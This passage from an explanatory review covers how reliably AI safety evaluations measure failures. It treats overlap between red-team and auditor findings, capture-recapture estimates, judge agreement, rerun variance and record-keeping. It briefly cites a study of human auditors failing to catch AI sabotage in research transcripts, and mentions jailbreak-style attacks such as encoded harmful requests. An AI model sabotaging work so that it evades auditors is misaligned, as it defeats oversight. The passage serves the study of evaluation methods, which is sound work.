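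False findings also lower the overlap, because two judges who make unrelated mistakes seldom make the same one. Suppose 10 of the red team's 40 findings and 5 of the auditor's 25 are false, with none shared. The real lists then have 30 and 20 failures, and they share 10 of 40 distinct failures, an overlap of 0.25. Finally, whoever compared the lists may have sorted the findings too finely, counting two descriptions of one failure as two failures.

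High overlap is just as ambiguous. If two teams used different prompts and different judges and still reported the same failure, it is probably not an artefact of either test. The match is much weaker evidence if the teams shared a component. Suppose a model has 100 failures, and both methods use a judge that can recognise only 40 of them. If each method reports 30 of those 40 at random, the two lists will share about 22 and have an overlap of 0.6. The other 60 failures will never appear on either list, however long the tests run. Shared seed prompts can also hide failures from both methods, as can a shared attacker model that never generates certain attacks. A shared judge also puts the same false findings on both lists, which makes them look confirmed. A shared scoring format may also cause agreement.

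### The evaluator effect

Evaluators in usability testing look for the difficulties people have with a product, and researchers have long run experiments comparing the lists of problems that evaluators compile independently. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators analysed the same four videotaped sessions and detected 93 problems in total. All four found 20% of them, while 46% were on only one evaluator's list. Since everyone watched the same tapes, the differences came from what the evaluators noticed and what they considered a problem.

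Hertzum and Jacobsen's *The evaluator effect* reviewed eleven studies and found that any-two agreement, the Jaccard overlap averaged over every pair of evaluators, ranged from 5% to 65%. Evaluators differed whether they were novices or experienced, and on severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) gave recorded sessions to 19 usability professionals. The nine who analysed moderated sessions each reported, on average, only 33% of the problems that the nine reported between them.

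Conditions varied much more in Rolf Molich's Comparative Usability Evaluations. In the first, four teams evaluated a desktop calendar program and largely chose their own methods, tasks and participants. In *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, Sauro counts 162 problems across the four reports. All four teams found only one of them. Any-two agreement was about 4%.

Molich's fourth comparison is closer to the problem of comparing different test methods. Seventeen professional teams evaluated a hotel's website, nine with usability tests and eight with expert reviews. They reported 340 different issues, of which 205 were each reported by only one team. The study classified 61 of those 205 as serious or critical. By Sauro's figures, agreement between teams that used the same method was also low, at 17% among the usability testers and 10.5% among the expert reviewers. A 12%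 overlap between a usability test and an expert review of that website would therefore not have shown that the difference in method caused the disagreement.

Sauro collected 33 agreement figures from the literature and found a median of 27%. The median was 59% where evaluators had watched the same participants. A later review, MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?*, puts average agreement at about 17% in studies with few controls. Watching the same sessions makes evaluators' lists more alike, but it also limits them to the problems that occurred in those sessions. Likewise, two AI judges reading the same transcripts will probably agree more than two red teams that each write their own prompts, but the judges will miss any failures that only other prompts would trigger.

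### How merging duplicates changes the figure

Few studies explain how they decided which findings were the same. Only one of the studies in Sauro's review gave a definition.

Hornbæk and Frøkjær tested how much overlap depends on who decides which findings match. Fifty novice evaluators ran usability tests and matched the resulting problems, individually and in teams, and ten experts independently matched the same problems. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%, and the evaluator effect, the tendency of evaluators to find different problems, was similar in size whether individuals, teams or experts did the matching. But the three groups fundamentally disagreed about which problems were similar, so two people can report the same amount of overlap without agreeing on which findings overlap.

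The choice of rule can also change the figure. The table shows invented results from applying three rules to the same raw reports from a red team and an auditor. The last column is an estimate of the total number of failures, including those neither method found. The next part explains this estimate.

| Findings count as the same if they share | Red team | Auditor | On both lists | Jaccard overlap | Estimated total |
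|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and attack technique | 60 | 35 | 5 | 0.06 | 420 |
| Behaviour | 40 | 25 | 10 | 0.18 | 100 |
| Broad type of harm | 12 | 10 | 8 | 0.57 | 15 |

Under the narrowest rule, the plain and encoded requests for a scam email count as two failures and hundreds more seem to remain undiscovered, while under the broadest rule the search looks nearly complete. None of the rules is wrong, though an engineer who wants to know how many repairs the model needs might prefer to count two failures as one if the same repair would fix both.

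The same difficulty arises when software merges findings. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), Li, Hays and colleagues sorted failures from recorded sessions of AI coding agents. They got 538 categories when they grouped the failures by how similar their descriptions were, and 451 when they had a language model group failures that the same mitigation would address.

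### Estimating what both methods missed

Overlap can also be used to estimate how many failures neither method found. The technique, capture-recapture, comes from biology. A biologist catches n₁ animals, marks them and releases them. Later the biologist catches n₂ animals, of which m have marks. If marked animals are as common in the second catch as in the whole population of N, then

m/n₂ = n₁/N, which gives N = n₁ × n₂/m

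For the red team and the auditor, N = 40 × 25/10 = 100. The auditor found 10 of the red team's 40 failures, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all failures, its 25 findings imply a total of 100. The two methods together found 55 different failures, so an estimated 45 remain unseen.

With so few shared findings the estimate is rough. Even if every assumption holds, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 130. And the assumptions are demanding:

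- The set of failures must stay the same between the tests, so the developer can't repair or update the model in between.
- Every finding must be real. Removing the 15 false findings in the earlier example cuts the estimate from 100 to 60 (30 × 20/10).
- The comparison must match findings correctly.
- A failure that one method finds must be neither more nor less likely than other failures to be found by the other method.

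The last condition holds if at least one method is equally likely to find every failure. It usually doesn't hold, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 100 failures, 30 easy to find and 70 hard, and two methods work independently. Each method finds an easy failure with probability 0.8 and a hard one with probability 0.05.

| Faults | Number | Expected on each list | Expected on both lists |
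|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 24 | 19.2 |
| Hard | 70 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| All | 100 | 27.5 | 19.4 |

The estimated total is 27.5 × 27.5/19.4, or about 39. The two methods have found about 36 distinct faults, so the developer would conclude that roughly 3 remain, when 64 do. The overlap is 0.54, which would look like good agreement. Each method finds 70% of the faults on the other's list because both lists consist mostly of easy faults. The estimated total is too low because the formula applies that 70% to all faults.

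AI failures are probably uneven in this way, as the repeated attacks on HarmBench requests suggested. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) likewise models each prompt as having its own hidden chance of failure, so prompts with no observed failures may still differ greatly in how likely they are to fail.

Specialisation causes the opposite error. Suppose that 50 of the 100 faults appear in conversation and 50 in the use of software tools. The red team finds conversational faults with probability 0.8 and tool faults with probability 0.1, and the auditor's probabilities are reversed. Each list has 45 faults and only 8 faults appear on both, so the estimate is 45 × 45/8, or about 253. The two methods have found 82 of the 100 faults, but the formula implies that another 171 remain undiscovered.

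A single expression covers both errors. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two methods' chances of finding a particular fault. With large numbers of faults, the estimate tends towards

N / (1 + c), where c = covariance of p₁ and p₂ / (mean of p₁ × mean of p₂)

The covariance is positive when the faults that are easy for one method are easy for the other, and the estimate is then too low. It is negative when the methods specialise, and the estimate is then too high. In the two examples c is 1.56 and −0.60. Two lists provide only n₁, n₂ and m, and c cannot be calculated from them. Both effects may well be present in a real pair of methods.

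### What more lists add

With three or more methods, evaluators can compare the estimates from different pairs. If the red team and the auditor give an estimated total of 100 failures, while two auditors built on the same model give 40, the shared model is a likely reason for the lower estimate. Evaluators can also count how many methods found each failure. A larger share of failures found by only one method suggests that more are still hidden.

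The statistician Anne Chao turned this idea into a lower bound. If f₁ is the number of failures that exactly one of k methods found, and f₂ the number that exactly two found, the number still unseen is at least about

((k − 1)/k) × f₁²/(2f₂)

The bound allows some failures to be harder to find than others. For two methods with lists of equal length, it gives the same total as capture-recapture, so the misleading estimate of 39 in the example of easy and hard faults should be read as "at least 39". Adding methods raises the bound. With the same 100 faults and the same probabilities, the expected counts give a bound of about 44 for three methods and about 73 for five. The bound still assumes that the methods are interchangeable. Specialized methods can push it above the true total, as in the example of conversational and tool faults, where it also gives 253.

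### Capture-recapture in software inspection

Software engineers have tested these estimates on documents with a known number of defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center who had inspected eight requirements documents. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects, and six to eight people had read it independently. Inspectors sometimes described the same defect in different places and different words, so two people first consolidated the lists. The researchers then formed every possible team of two or more inspectors and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

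The estimates were mostly too low. With two inspectors, the three most stable estimators had median errors of 36% to 52% below the true number. The one closest to the formula above, which allows for differences in inspectors' skill but treats all defects as equally findable, was 45% too low. With three inspectors, the same three estimators had median errors of 28% to 34% below the true number. Chao's estimators were closer on average but occasionally far off, with at least one estimate 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues concluded that no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and for four or more they recommended an estimator that allows for some defects being easier to find than others.

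Scaling the estimate up to compensate for the typical error measured on other documents did not work for teams of two or three. Estimates that had been far too low stayed too low, and those that had been only slightly low or about right became too high.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that violated assumptions led to underestimates, and proposed sorting defects by how many inspectors had found them before estimating. One version of this helped, but another, which separated out the defects that only one inspector had found, made the estimates too high. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) concluded that most evaluations favoured the same kind of model as Briand and colleagues did, and that the field still needed experience of using it in practice.

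These results are a warning for AI testing, where comparisons often involve only two methods. The NASA inspectors also had an easier task than a red team does. Each document was short and fixed, and every defect in it was known, so the researchers didn't have to worry about false findings.

### How often people rediscover security flaws

Security researchers study a related quantity, how often someone independently finds a software flaw that another person has already found. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a rate of 12.7% across their dataset. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9% for Android in 2016 and 2017.

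If later searchers had the same chance of finding every flaw, a rediscovery rate of 12.7% would mean that they find about an eighth of all flaws and that most remain undiscovered. But once a company fixes a flaw, nobody can find it in the current version, which lowers the rediscovery rate regardless of how many other flaws exist. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure, which fits this explanation, although other causes could produce the same pattern. Repairing an AI model between two red-teaming campaigns would likewise make capture-recapture overestimate the number of failures.

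*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, a 2023 study of the Chromium and Firefox reward programmes, uses the probability of rediscovery to measure how hard a flaw is to find. This suggests that overlap can be useful without an estimate of the total number of failures. If two unconnected red teams both find a failure, an attacker will probably find it too, so the developer has a reason to repair it first. A failure on only one list may be harder to find, but the hotel website study showed that it may be just as serious.

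### Use on AI failures

No published study appears to apply the two-list estimate to failures found in the same AI model by different red teams, or by a red team and an automated auditor. The closest work uses a single stream of observations instead of two lists.

Li and colleagues estimate the chance that the next session with an AI agent will show a type of failure that testing hasn't yet revealed. The classic Good–Turing estimate divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 60 types of failure appeared once each in 1,000 sessions, the next session has about a 6% chance of showing a new type. Li and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on this chance, which developers can check after every session and stop testing when it is low enough. In their experiments on 4,961 recorded coding sessions, they needed an average of 3,045 sampled sessions to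 certify that the chance was below 10%, even with perfect labelling of failures.

This method limits the chance that a session will show an unseen type of failure, whereas capture-recapture estimates how many unseen types there are. A 6% chance could come from six unseen types that each occur in 1% of sessions, or from 6,000 that each occur in one session in 100,000. Li and colleagues also note that their limit ignores how much harm a failure would do. The method requires test sessions that represent expected use, or that differ from it in a known way, and a red team that deliberately follows up its own successes doesn't provide them.

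Other machine learning papers use related methods. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a Chao estimate of the number of distinct prompt changes that affect performance, and cautions that the estimate covers only changes its own sampling process could have reached. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good–Turing reasoning to the situations a deployed system may encounter, and treats deciding what counts as a distinct situation as a key step. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems language models know, using a smoothed Good–Turing estimate because the plain one varies too much from sample to sample.

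A red team could collect the data for a capture-recapture estimate with fairly little effort by splitting into four or more groups that work separately and recording which groups find each failure. If the final report merges everyone's findings and deletes the duplicates, nobody can calculate the estimate afterwards.

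## Repeating an evaluation with one thing changed

An evaluator needs to know how much the results of a benchmark or a red team vary when each is repeated before asking why the two disagree. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives a hypothetical example in which a team ranks ten language models on a reasoning benchmark and a colleague runs the same benchmark the next day. The colleague gets a different order, even among the top models. The models haven't changed, but the colleague used a slightly different prompt template, a different random seed and different people to score the open-ended answers. If changes like these can reorder models on a single benchmark, a red team that ranks the models differently hasn't necessarily measured anything different.

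### The ceiling on agreement

Statisticians treat a measured score as a true score plus an error. Reliability, meaning how closely a method repeats its own result, is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences between models:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

A reliability of 1 means the scores contain no error, and 0 means they are pure noise. The usual way to estimate reliability is to run a test twice on the same models and correlate the two sets of scores.

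Errors in either of two tests weaken the correlation between them. If the errors are unrelated, then on average

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.7 and a red team has a reliability of 0.8, the expected correlation between their scores is √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.75, even when both measure the same property and the true correlation is 1. An evaluator who observes a correlation of 0.7 has therefore found nearly as much agreement as the two reliabilities allow. The limit is lower when a test is less reliable. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on psychological research on language models, gives the example of a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40, which can't be expected to correlate above 0.63 even with a perfect measure.

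Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true one. For the benchmark and the red team, an observed correlation of 0.6 implies a true correlation of about 0.8. However, the correction depends on accurate reliability estimates. If the evaluator had wrongly estimated both reliabilities at 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 1.2, which is impossible. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the correction to human personality questionnaires, caps such values at 1 and warns that underestimated reliabilities inflate the corrected correlations.

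The ceiling also holds only if the two tests make unrelated errors. If both use the same judge, its mistakes may raise their correlation above the ceiling.

A test's reliability depends on how much the models being tested differ. Suppose the error in a test has a standard deviation of 3 points. Among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 100/(100 + 9), or 0.92. Among a few leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, it is 0.5. A benchmark may therefore separate good models from bad ones very consistently and still be nearly useless for choosing between the best two.

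How much a test's scores vary between runs also depends on what the evaluator changes. The scores may be nearly the same when the same judge marks the test twice, but quite different with a new judge. If the benchmark and the red team use different judges, any estimate of the highest agreement they could reach has to account for variation between judges. Evaluators can measure how much variation each part of an evaluation contributes by changing one part at a time.

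### Changing nothing

The simplest experiment is to run the same test again. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At the highest temperature, between 13% and 24% of the prompts, depending on the model, got different labels with different seeds. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely next word, so the seed shouldn't matter, but 5% to 12% of prompts still got different labels. Some of these differences came from the judge, not the model.

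*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains how a model can give different answers even at a temperature of 0. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. These rounding differences sometimes change which word is most likely, and the rest of the response then diverges. In repeated runs, only 12% to 58% of responses were identical, but just 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed. Most of those changes cancelled out, so the paper's summary measure of harm moved by 0.01 to 0.06.

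The overall failure rate can therefore stay about the same between runs even when different prompts fail. Instability also varied by topic. Larsen sorted prompts by keyword and found that 89% of those about copyright were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 responses got the same label), compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Two evaluations might therefore disagree about copyright only because the model's responses to the same prompt vary.

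Rerunning the same prompts reveals only part of the sampling error. For a benchmark of 200 requests with a failure rate of 4%, the standard error is

√(0.04 × 0.96/200) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 8%. This describes how much the rate would vary if the evaluator drew 200 new requests from the same population. If 8 of the original requests always fail and the other 192 never do, rerunning them will give exactly 4% every time, though another 200 requests could easily give 2% or 7%. If instead every request has a 4% chance of failing, reruns will vary by the full 1.4 points. Perfect repetition is therefore compatible with a lot of uncertainty about other prompts.

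When trials are clustered, the true error is larger than this formula gives. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used the automated audit Petri to compare ways of filtering training data. It ran 1,500 audits per method, using 100 starting instructions for each of 15 types of failure, and scores within a type tended to be similar. If the correlation within each type were only 0.1, the 1,500 audits would give about as much precision as 140 independent ones. Pairing reduced the error because every method faced the same starting instructions, which cancelled out differences in difficulty. Even so, the clearest difference between two filtering methods was 0.12 points on a 10-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.25.

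Evaluators can measure the variation directly by repeating the whole test. Anthropic did this with Bloom, its tool for generating evaluations automatically. It produced three sets of 100 test runs for each model and behaviour and reported the standard deviation between sets. Three sets give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be from about half to about six times the reported value.

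Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, repeated automated audits ten times. In their tool, SimpleAudit, an AI auditor questions a target model about a fixed set of scenarios, and a judge model grades the conversation. With eight scenarios and a safety-trained target, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100. The average of nine runs typically differed from it by 0.9 points, and they conclude that scores stabilise within about a point by the tenth run.

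That conclusion is too optimistic, because the nine runs are among the ten that they are compared with. Leaving out one run moves the average by a ninth of the distance between that run and the ten-run average, so a distance of 8.3 points produces a shift of only 0.9. If the runs are independent, the average of ten new runs would typically differ from the long-run average by about 2.8 points. On this test, ten runs per model could reliably detect a 20-point difference between two models but not a 5-point one. Results varied less in a larger version with 36 scenarios, where the standard deviation between runs was about 5 points for the two models for which the paper reports it.

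Scores on the same test can also vary more for some models than for others. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) ran a safety benchmark five times on each model and found that scores generally varied more after fine-tuning (further training on new data). A margin of error measured on the original model may therefore be too narrow for a fine-tuned version.

### Changing the judge

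Researchers isolate the effect of the judge by having different people or models label the same responses. Two benchmarks from 2024, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, came with their own AI judges. These judges agreed closely with human labels in their developers' tests, and many later studies relied on them. More recent work has tested how well such judges do on other responses and how well people agree with each other.

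*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six people label 30 responses each for violations of a rubric. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) had two safety experts label 270 responses. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared three people with two AI judges on 80 samples of models' reasoning and final answers. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts checked an AI judge's verdicts on mental health counselling. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three safety classifiers, models trained to flag harmful text. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) gave the same responses to one judge model with 12 differently worded instructions, then tried three judge models.

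| Labels compared | Study | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.76 |
| Two people | *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 0.69 |
| Person and AI judge | *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 |
| Person and AI judge | *Chain of Risk* | 0.71 (reasoning), 0.74 (final answers) |
| Person and AI judge | *MHSafeEval* | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Two AI judges | Larsen | 0.62 |
| Two AI judges | *RAG-Safety-Bench* | 0.47 to 0.66 |
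| Same AI judge, different instructions | Zhang | 0.62 on average |
| Different AI judges and instructions | Zhang | 0.47 on average |

People sometimes disagree about what is harmful, and in some studies AI judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. A judge can't do much better than this when it is measured against one person's labels. The studies used different responses and definitions, so small differences in the table mean little. The kappa values from *MHSafeEval* are low partly because most of the sample was harmful, which made chance agreement high. The judge still matched the experts on 78% to 87% of responses.

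Judges can report similar failure rates but disagree about which responses are failures. The three classifiers in *RAG-Safety-Bench* flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of responses. But one of them, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the other two did, but more about chemical and radiological weapons. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) likewise found that AI judges were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Two evaluators using different judges could therefore report almost the same failure rate and recommend different repairs.

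Zhang's experiment shows how much the judge's instructions alone can change the measured failure rate. Six models each answered HarmBench's 400 requests once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers under all 12 sets of instructions, which shared a definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's measured rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of this range came from superficial rewording rather than more substantial changes, such as asking the judge to assess each claim separately. For GPT-4.1, the range was only 2.1 percentage points. The range also depended on the type of harm. It was 39.6 points for copyright and zero for harassment, where the judge found no failures under any instructions.

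The rankings were more stable than the rates. On average, two sets of instructions ordered fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models differently. DeepSeek V3 was consistently the least safe, but the order of models in the middle was less certain. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which instructions were right. Even so, a developer who reports one failure rate from one set of instructions leaves out a source of variation that may be larger than the sampling error.

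Human labels make it possible to measure errors as well as disagreement. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports that its AI judge had a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%. The judge missed 26 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones, so these rates are shares of all 270 responses. The paper also reports that 94.4% of the responses the judge flagged were unsafe, which implies about 195 unsafe responses and 75 safe ones. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

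These are the error rates needed to correct for judge errors. The paper treats its attack success rates as lower bounds because the judge missed more violations than it falsely flagged. That is true of this sample, in which most responses were unsafe, but the same judge would give a failure rate of about 21% for a model that actually failed 10% of the time.

Judges do worst on the unusual text that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on four open-weight models' responses to several kinds of attack, and compared them with the verdicts of four AI judges, including HarmBench's. On a balanced subset, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unmodified requests, and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's.

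The researchers labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals. Because refusals are easy to classify, the results show how judges perform on the responses that determine an attack success rate, and don't mean that a judge is right only half the time on an ordinary benchmark. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful. In one comparison, correcting for false positives moved an attack that tries many variations of each request from the highest success rate of any method to the lowest.

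Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. For some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, three of the four judges were right at most 30% of the time, far below their overall accuracy. High agreement between AI judges may therefore only mean that they share weaknesses.

Some of a judge's mistakes also matter more than others. Gautam and colleagues compared local judges with a GPT-5 judge and counted how often the local judges rated a case as low-severity or a pass when GPT-5 had rated it high or critical. The smallest judge did this 44% of the time, and the two largest did so about 10% of the time. Repeated GPT-5 ratings disagreed in the same way 4% of the time, so only about 6 percentage points of the larger models' rate came from differences between judges.

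### Changing the prompt format or software

Two teams can test the same models on the same benchmark questions and get different results, because the benchmark's name doesn't specify everything about how to run it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and compared some of their results with those of HELM, a large benchmark study that had used 14 of the same benchmarks.

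On ten of the 14 benchmarks, the mean Spearman rank correlation with HELM's results was 0.74. On the other four, which required a free response that exactly matched a label, it was 0.25. With this scoring, a model that answers "The label is positive" may get no credit when the expected answer is "positive". HELM's prompts included worked examples, which show a model how to format its answer, but Desai and colleagues gave none. The researchers concluded that formatting was the likely cause of the low correlation and left the four benchmarks out of their main analysis, which examines whether benchmarks said to measure the same thing agree.

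The figures are rough because only three models appeared in both datasets. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and swapping two neighbouring models lowers it from 1 to 0.5. A mean of 0.74 is about what ten benchmarks would give if five matched HELM's order exactly and five had one such swap. The contrast between the two groups is more informative than either figure. Multiple-choice benchmarks, which leave less room for formatting errors, showed strong agreement.

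Most of these benchmarks test ability rather than safety, but the same problem can arise wherever software looks for particular words. A safety benchmark that detects refusals by searching for "I cannot" will count "I won't help with that" as a failure. If one team's prompt encourages the first wording and another team's encourages the second, they will report different failure rates even if the model refuses equally often in both tests.

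### Changing the model or the testers

An evaluator who reaches a model over the internet usually can't verify that it is the same model as before. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to the companies hosting the models. They later collected new responses to 500 selected test items from each of 16 endpoints, the addresses to which users send requests for a particular model.

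The researchers first had to measure how much an endpoint's results vary when nothing is changed. On Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests with a stable classifier as judge, the median endpoint got a different verdict on 2.8% of items when the test was repeated. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the median was 25%. Its judge measures how similar a response is to reference answers and applies a cut-off, so a slight change of wording can reverse the verdict. A 10% change in verdicts would therefore be alarming on Do-Not-Answer but normal on TruthfulQA.

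One endpoint's verdicts differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items. The median was 25%, but repeated tests of this endpoint had differed on only 2.0% of items, so something behind the model's name had changed. The test can't show what, because replacing a model, compressing it or changing the software that runs it can all alter its behaviour. An evaluator who compared a benchmark score from before the change with a red-team result from after it would be comparing two different systems.

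The researchers also checked whether they could recognise models by their answers. The 16 endpoints represented 14 distinct models, and the method correctly identified 13 of them. It couldn't separate two catalogue entries, apparently because both led to the same model. Their responses matched each other more closely than either entry's matched its own earlier ones. Evaluators could use a saved set of responses in this way to check for changes before comparing new results with old ones.

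There is less evidence about the effect of changing the human testers. The usability studies found large differences between evaluators, but few studies have given several red teams the same AI model, instructions and budget. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), fourteen people varied widely in how accurately they judged whether AI research records contained sabotage, but each did too few audits to show whether some were consistently better than others. When several institutes test the same model, the team changes, but the software and the judge often change too.

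Replacing an AI auditor is easier. Gautam and colleagues tried different combinations of target, auditor and judge, and calculated how much of the variation in scores each role explained after setting aside the effects of the other two. The target explained 52%, the auditor 28% and the judge 25%. (These shares have different denominators, so they don't add up to 100%.) It is reassuring that the target mattered most, but the targets included models whose refusals the researchers had removed. Ordinary models differ less, so the auditor and judge would probably explain a larger share among them.

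The auditor matters more than you would expect from its 28%. A strict judge tends to lower every model's score by a similar amount, so the effect largely cancels out when two models are compared, but a different auditor can change the comparison. A weak auditor applies too little pressure to expose differences between models. When the researchers used GPT-5 as the auditor, all the safety-trained models scored so low that the differences between them nearly vanished. Two red teams could therefore disagree about whether one model is safer than another because one team is strong enough to make both models fail.

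### Three ways to reproduce a red-team finding

A benchmark result comes with a fixed procedure that someone else can repeat, but a red-team finding may consist of one conversation. People who say they "reproduced" the finding may mean they replayed the conversation, ran the search again or found the failure independently, and these support different conclusions.

Replaying a saved transcript means sending the same inputs to the model again. If the failure recurs, it wasn't a one-off accident or a recording error. Replay can also test a repair. Auditors in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted to save a successful attack and repeat it after the developer had changed the system. Giving the old transcript to a new judge is a weaker test because it checks only the verdict, not whether the model would repeat the behavior.

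A single replay that doesn't produce the failure proves little. If the failure occurs 20% of the time, an evaluator needs 14 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it. If 14 replays after a repair show no failure, the failure rate could still be 19%. Long conversations are harder to replay because the model may answer the second message differently, and the saved third message may then make no sense. If a repaired model passes every replay, the developer has blocked that sequence of messages, but a slightly different one might still produce the failure.

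Re-running the procedure means starting the search again with the same instructions, tools, budget and attacker, but without giving the attacker the prompts that succeeded before. This measures how reliably the search finds a failure. If an automated auditor finds a failure in 3 of 10 complete runs, its chance of finding that failure in any one run is probably between 7% and 65%, so a single run in which that auditor found nothing would be weak evidence that the failure was absent. Re-running can't rule out errors built into the procedure, because a judge that mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one may do so every time. A human red team needs new members to repeat the search, because people who have already found the failure can't start afresh.

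Independent rediscovery means that a different team, unaware of the finding, reports the same failure using its own methods. This is the best evidence that the failure isn't caused by one team's prompts or judge. A lack of rediscovery is only weak evidence against the finding, because a second team might have only a 30% chance of finding a real failure.

### How often automated audits repeat their findings

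Most published repeats of automated safety audits report how much the scores vary, but not whether the same failures recur. Gautam and colleagues ran Petri ten times for each combination of models. Petri's overall rating of concerning behaviour was stable enough over the ten runs to separate the safety-trained models from those without refusals almost perfectly. But two runs could give a model the same rating based on entirely different conversations.

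The clearest evidence about individual findings comes from software security. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran an AI-based bug scanner ten times with identical settings on the same version of Pillow, a Python image library. The ten runs reported 243 different possible bugs in total, but only 56 appeared in every run. Each run reported between 125 and 147 of them, typically a little over half.

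The scanner's individual decisions were much more consistent than its reports. Each run examined the same 8,115 candidate locations, and 93.1% of them got the same verdict every time. Because most candidates weren't bugs, inconsistent verdicts on the other 6.9% substantially changed the list of findings. The same could happen with a well-defended AI model that fails on few of an auditor's attempts.

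Repeating the scan found more bugs, with diminishing returns. On average, three runs found 76% of the bugs that the ten runs found in total, and five found 86%. According to the paper, ten runs of one scanner may all overlook the same bug, so reproducible results aren't necessarily complete. An AI safety auditor's results can also vary because it writes its own prompts and doesn't start from a fixed list of candidates. Its findings may well repeat less often than the scanner's, though no direct comparison exists.

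*ReproRepo* (2026), a different kind of audit, appeared steadier between runs. AI agents examined research code for problems that would stop others from reproducing the results, and their overall scores, such as the share of known problems found, had standard deviations of at most 2.7 percentage points between runs. However, an agent could find 60% of the problems in each of two runs without finding the same ones.

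A Jaccard overlap of 0.35 between two automated auditors is strong evidence that they report different things if repeated runs of each auditor overlap by 0.9, but hardly any evidence if those runs overlap by 0.4.

### What to record

Other people can't carry out these comparisons if a report gives only the model's name, the benchmark's name and a failure rate. Gautam and colleagues propose that comparative audits disclose at least the scenarios and scoring rubric, the number of conversational turns, the sampling settings, the number of reruns, and the versions of the target, auditor and judge. They also ask for confidence intervals, evidence of how much the judge affects the results, and a statement of what the scores don't establish. Zhang suggests also reporting the judge's exact instructions and the range of failure rates under several wordings of them.

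The record for a model reached over the internet should include the date, the provider, the exact model identifier and the raw responses. A later evaluator can use the saved responses to apply a new judge without running the model again, or to check whether the endpoint has changed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool for analysing hazards that automatically saves its own version, the model, the temperature and the random seed for each run. It also stores digital fingerprints of the inputs and responses, which reveal any later alteration. According to the paper, even these records can't guarantee identical output from a commercial provider.

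Red teams need to record their failed attempts as well as their successes, because a success rate can't be calculated without both. They also need to record any hints or earlier findings the testers had seen, so that readers can tell whether a rediscovery was independent. For work done with AI agents, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* recommends recording which parts the agent produced and what the human auditor accepted or changed. Otherwise, if a second team repeats the work with the same agent and gets a different result, it won't know whether the difference came from the agent or from the person using it.

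## Correlations between benchmarks across many models

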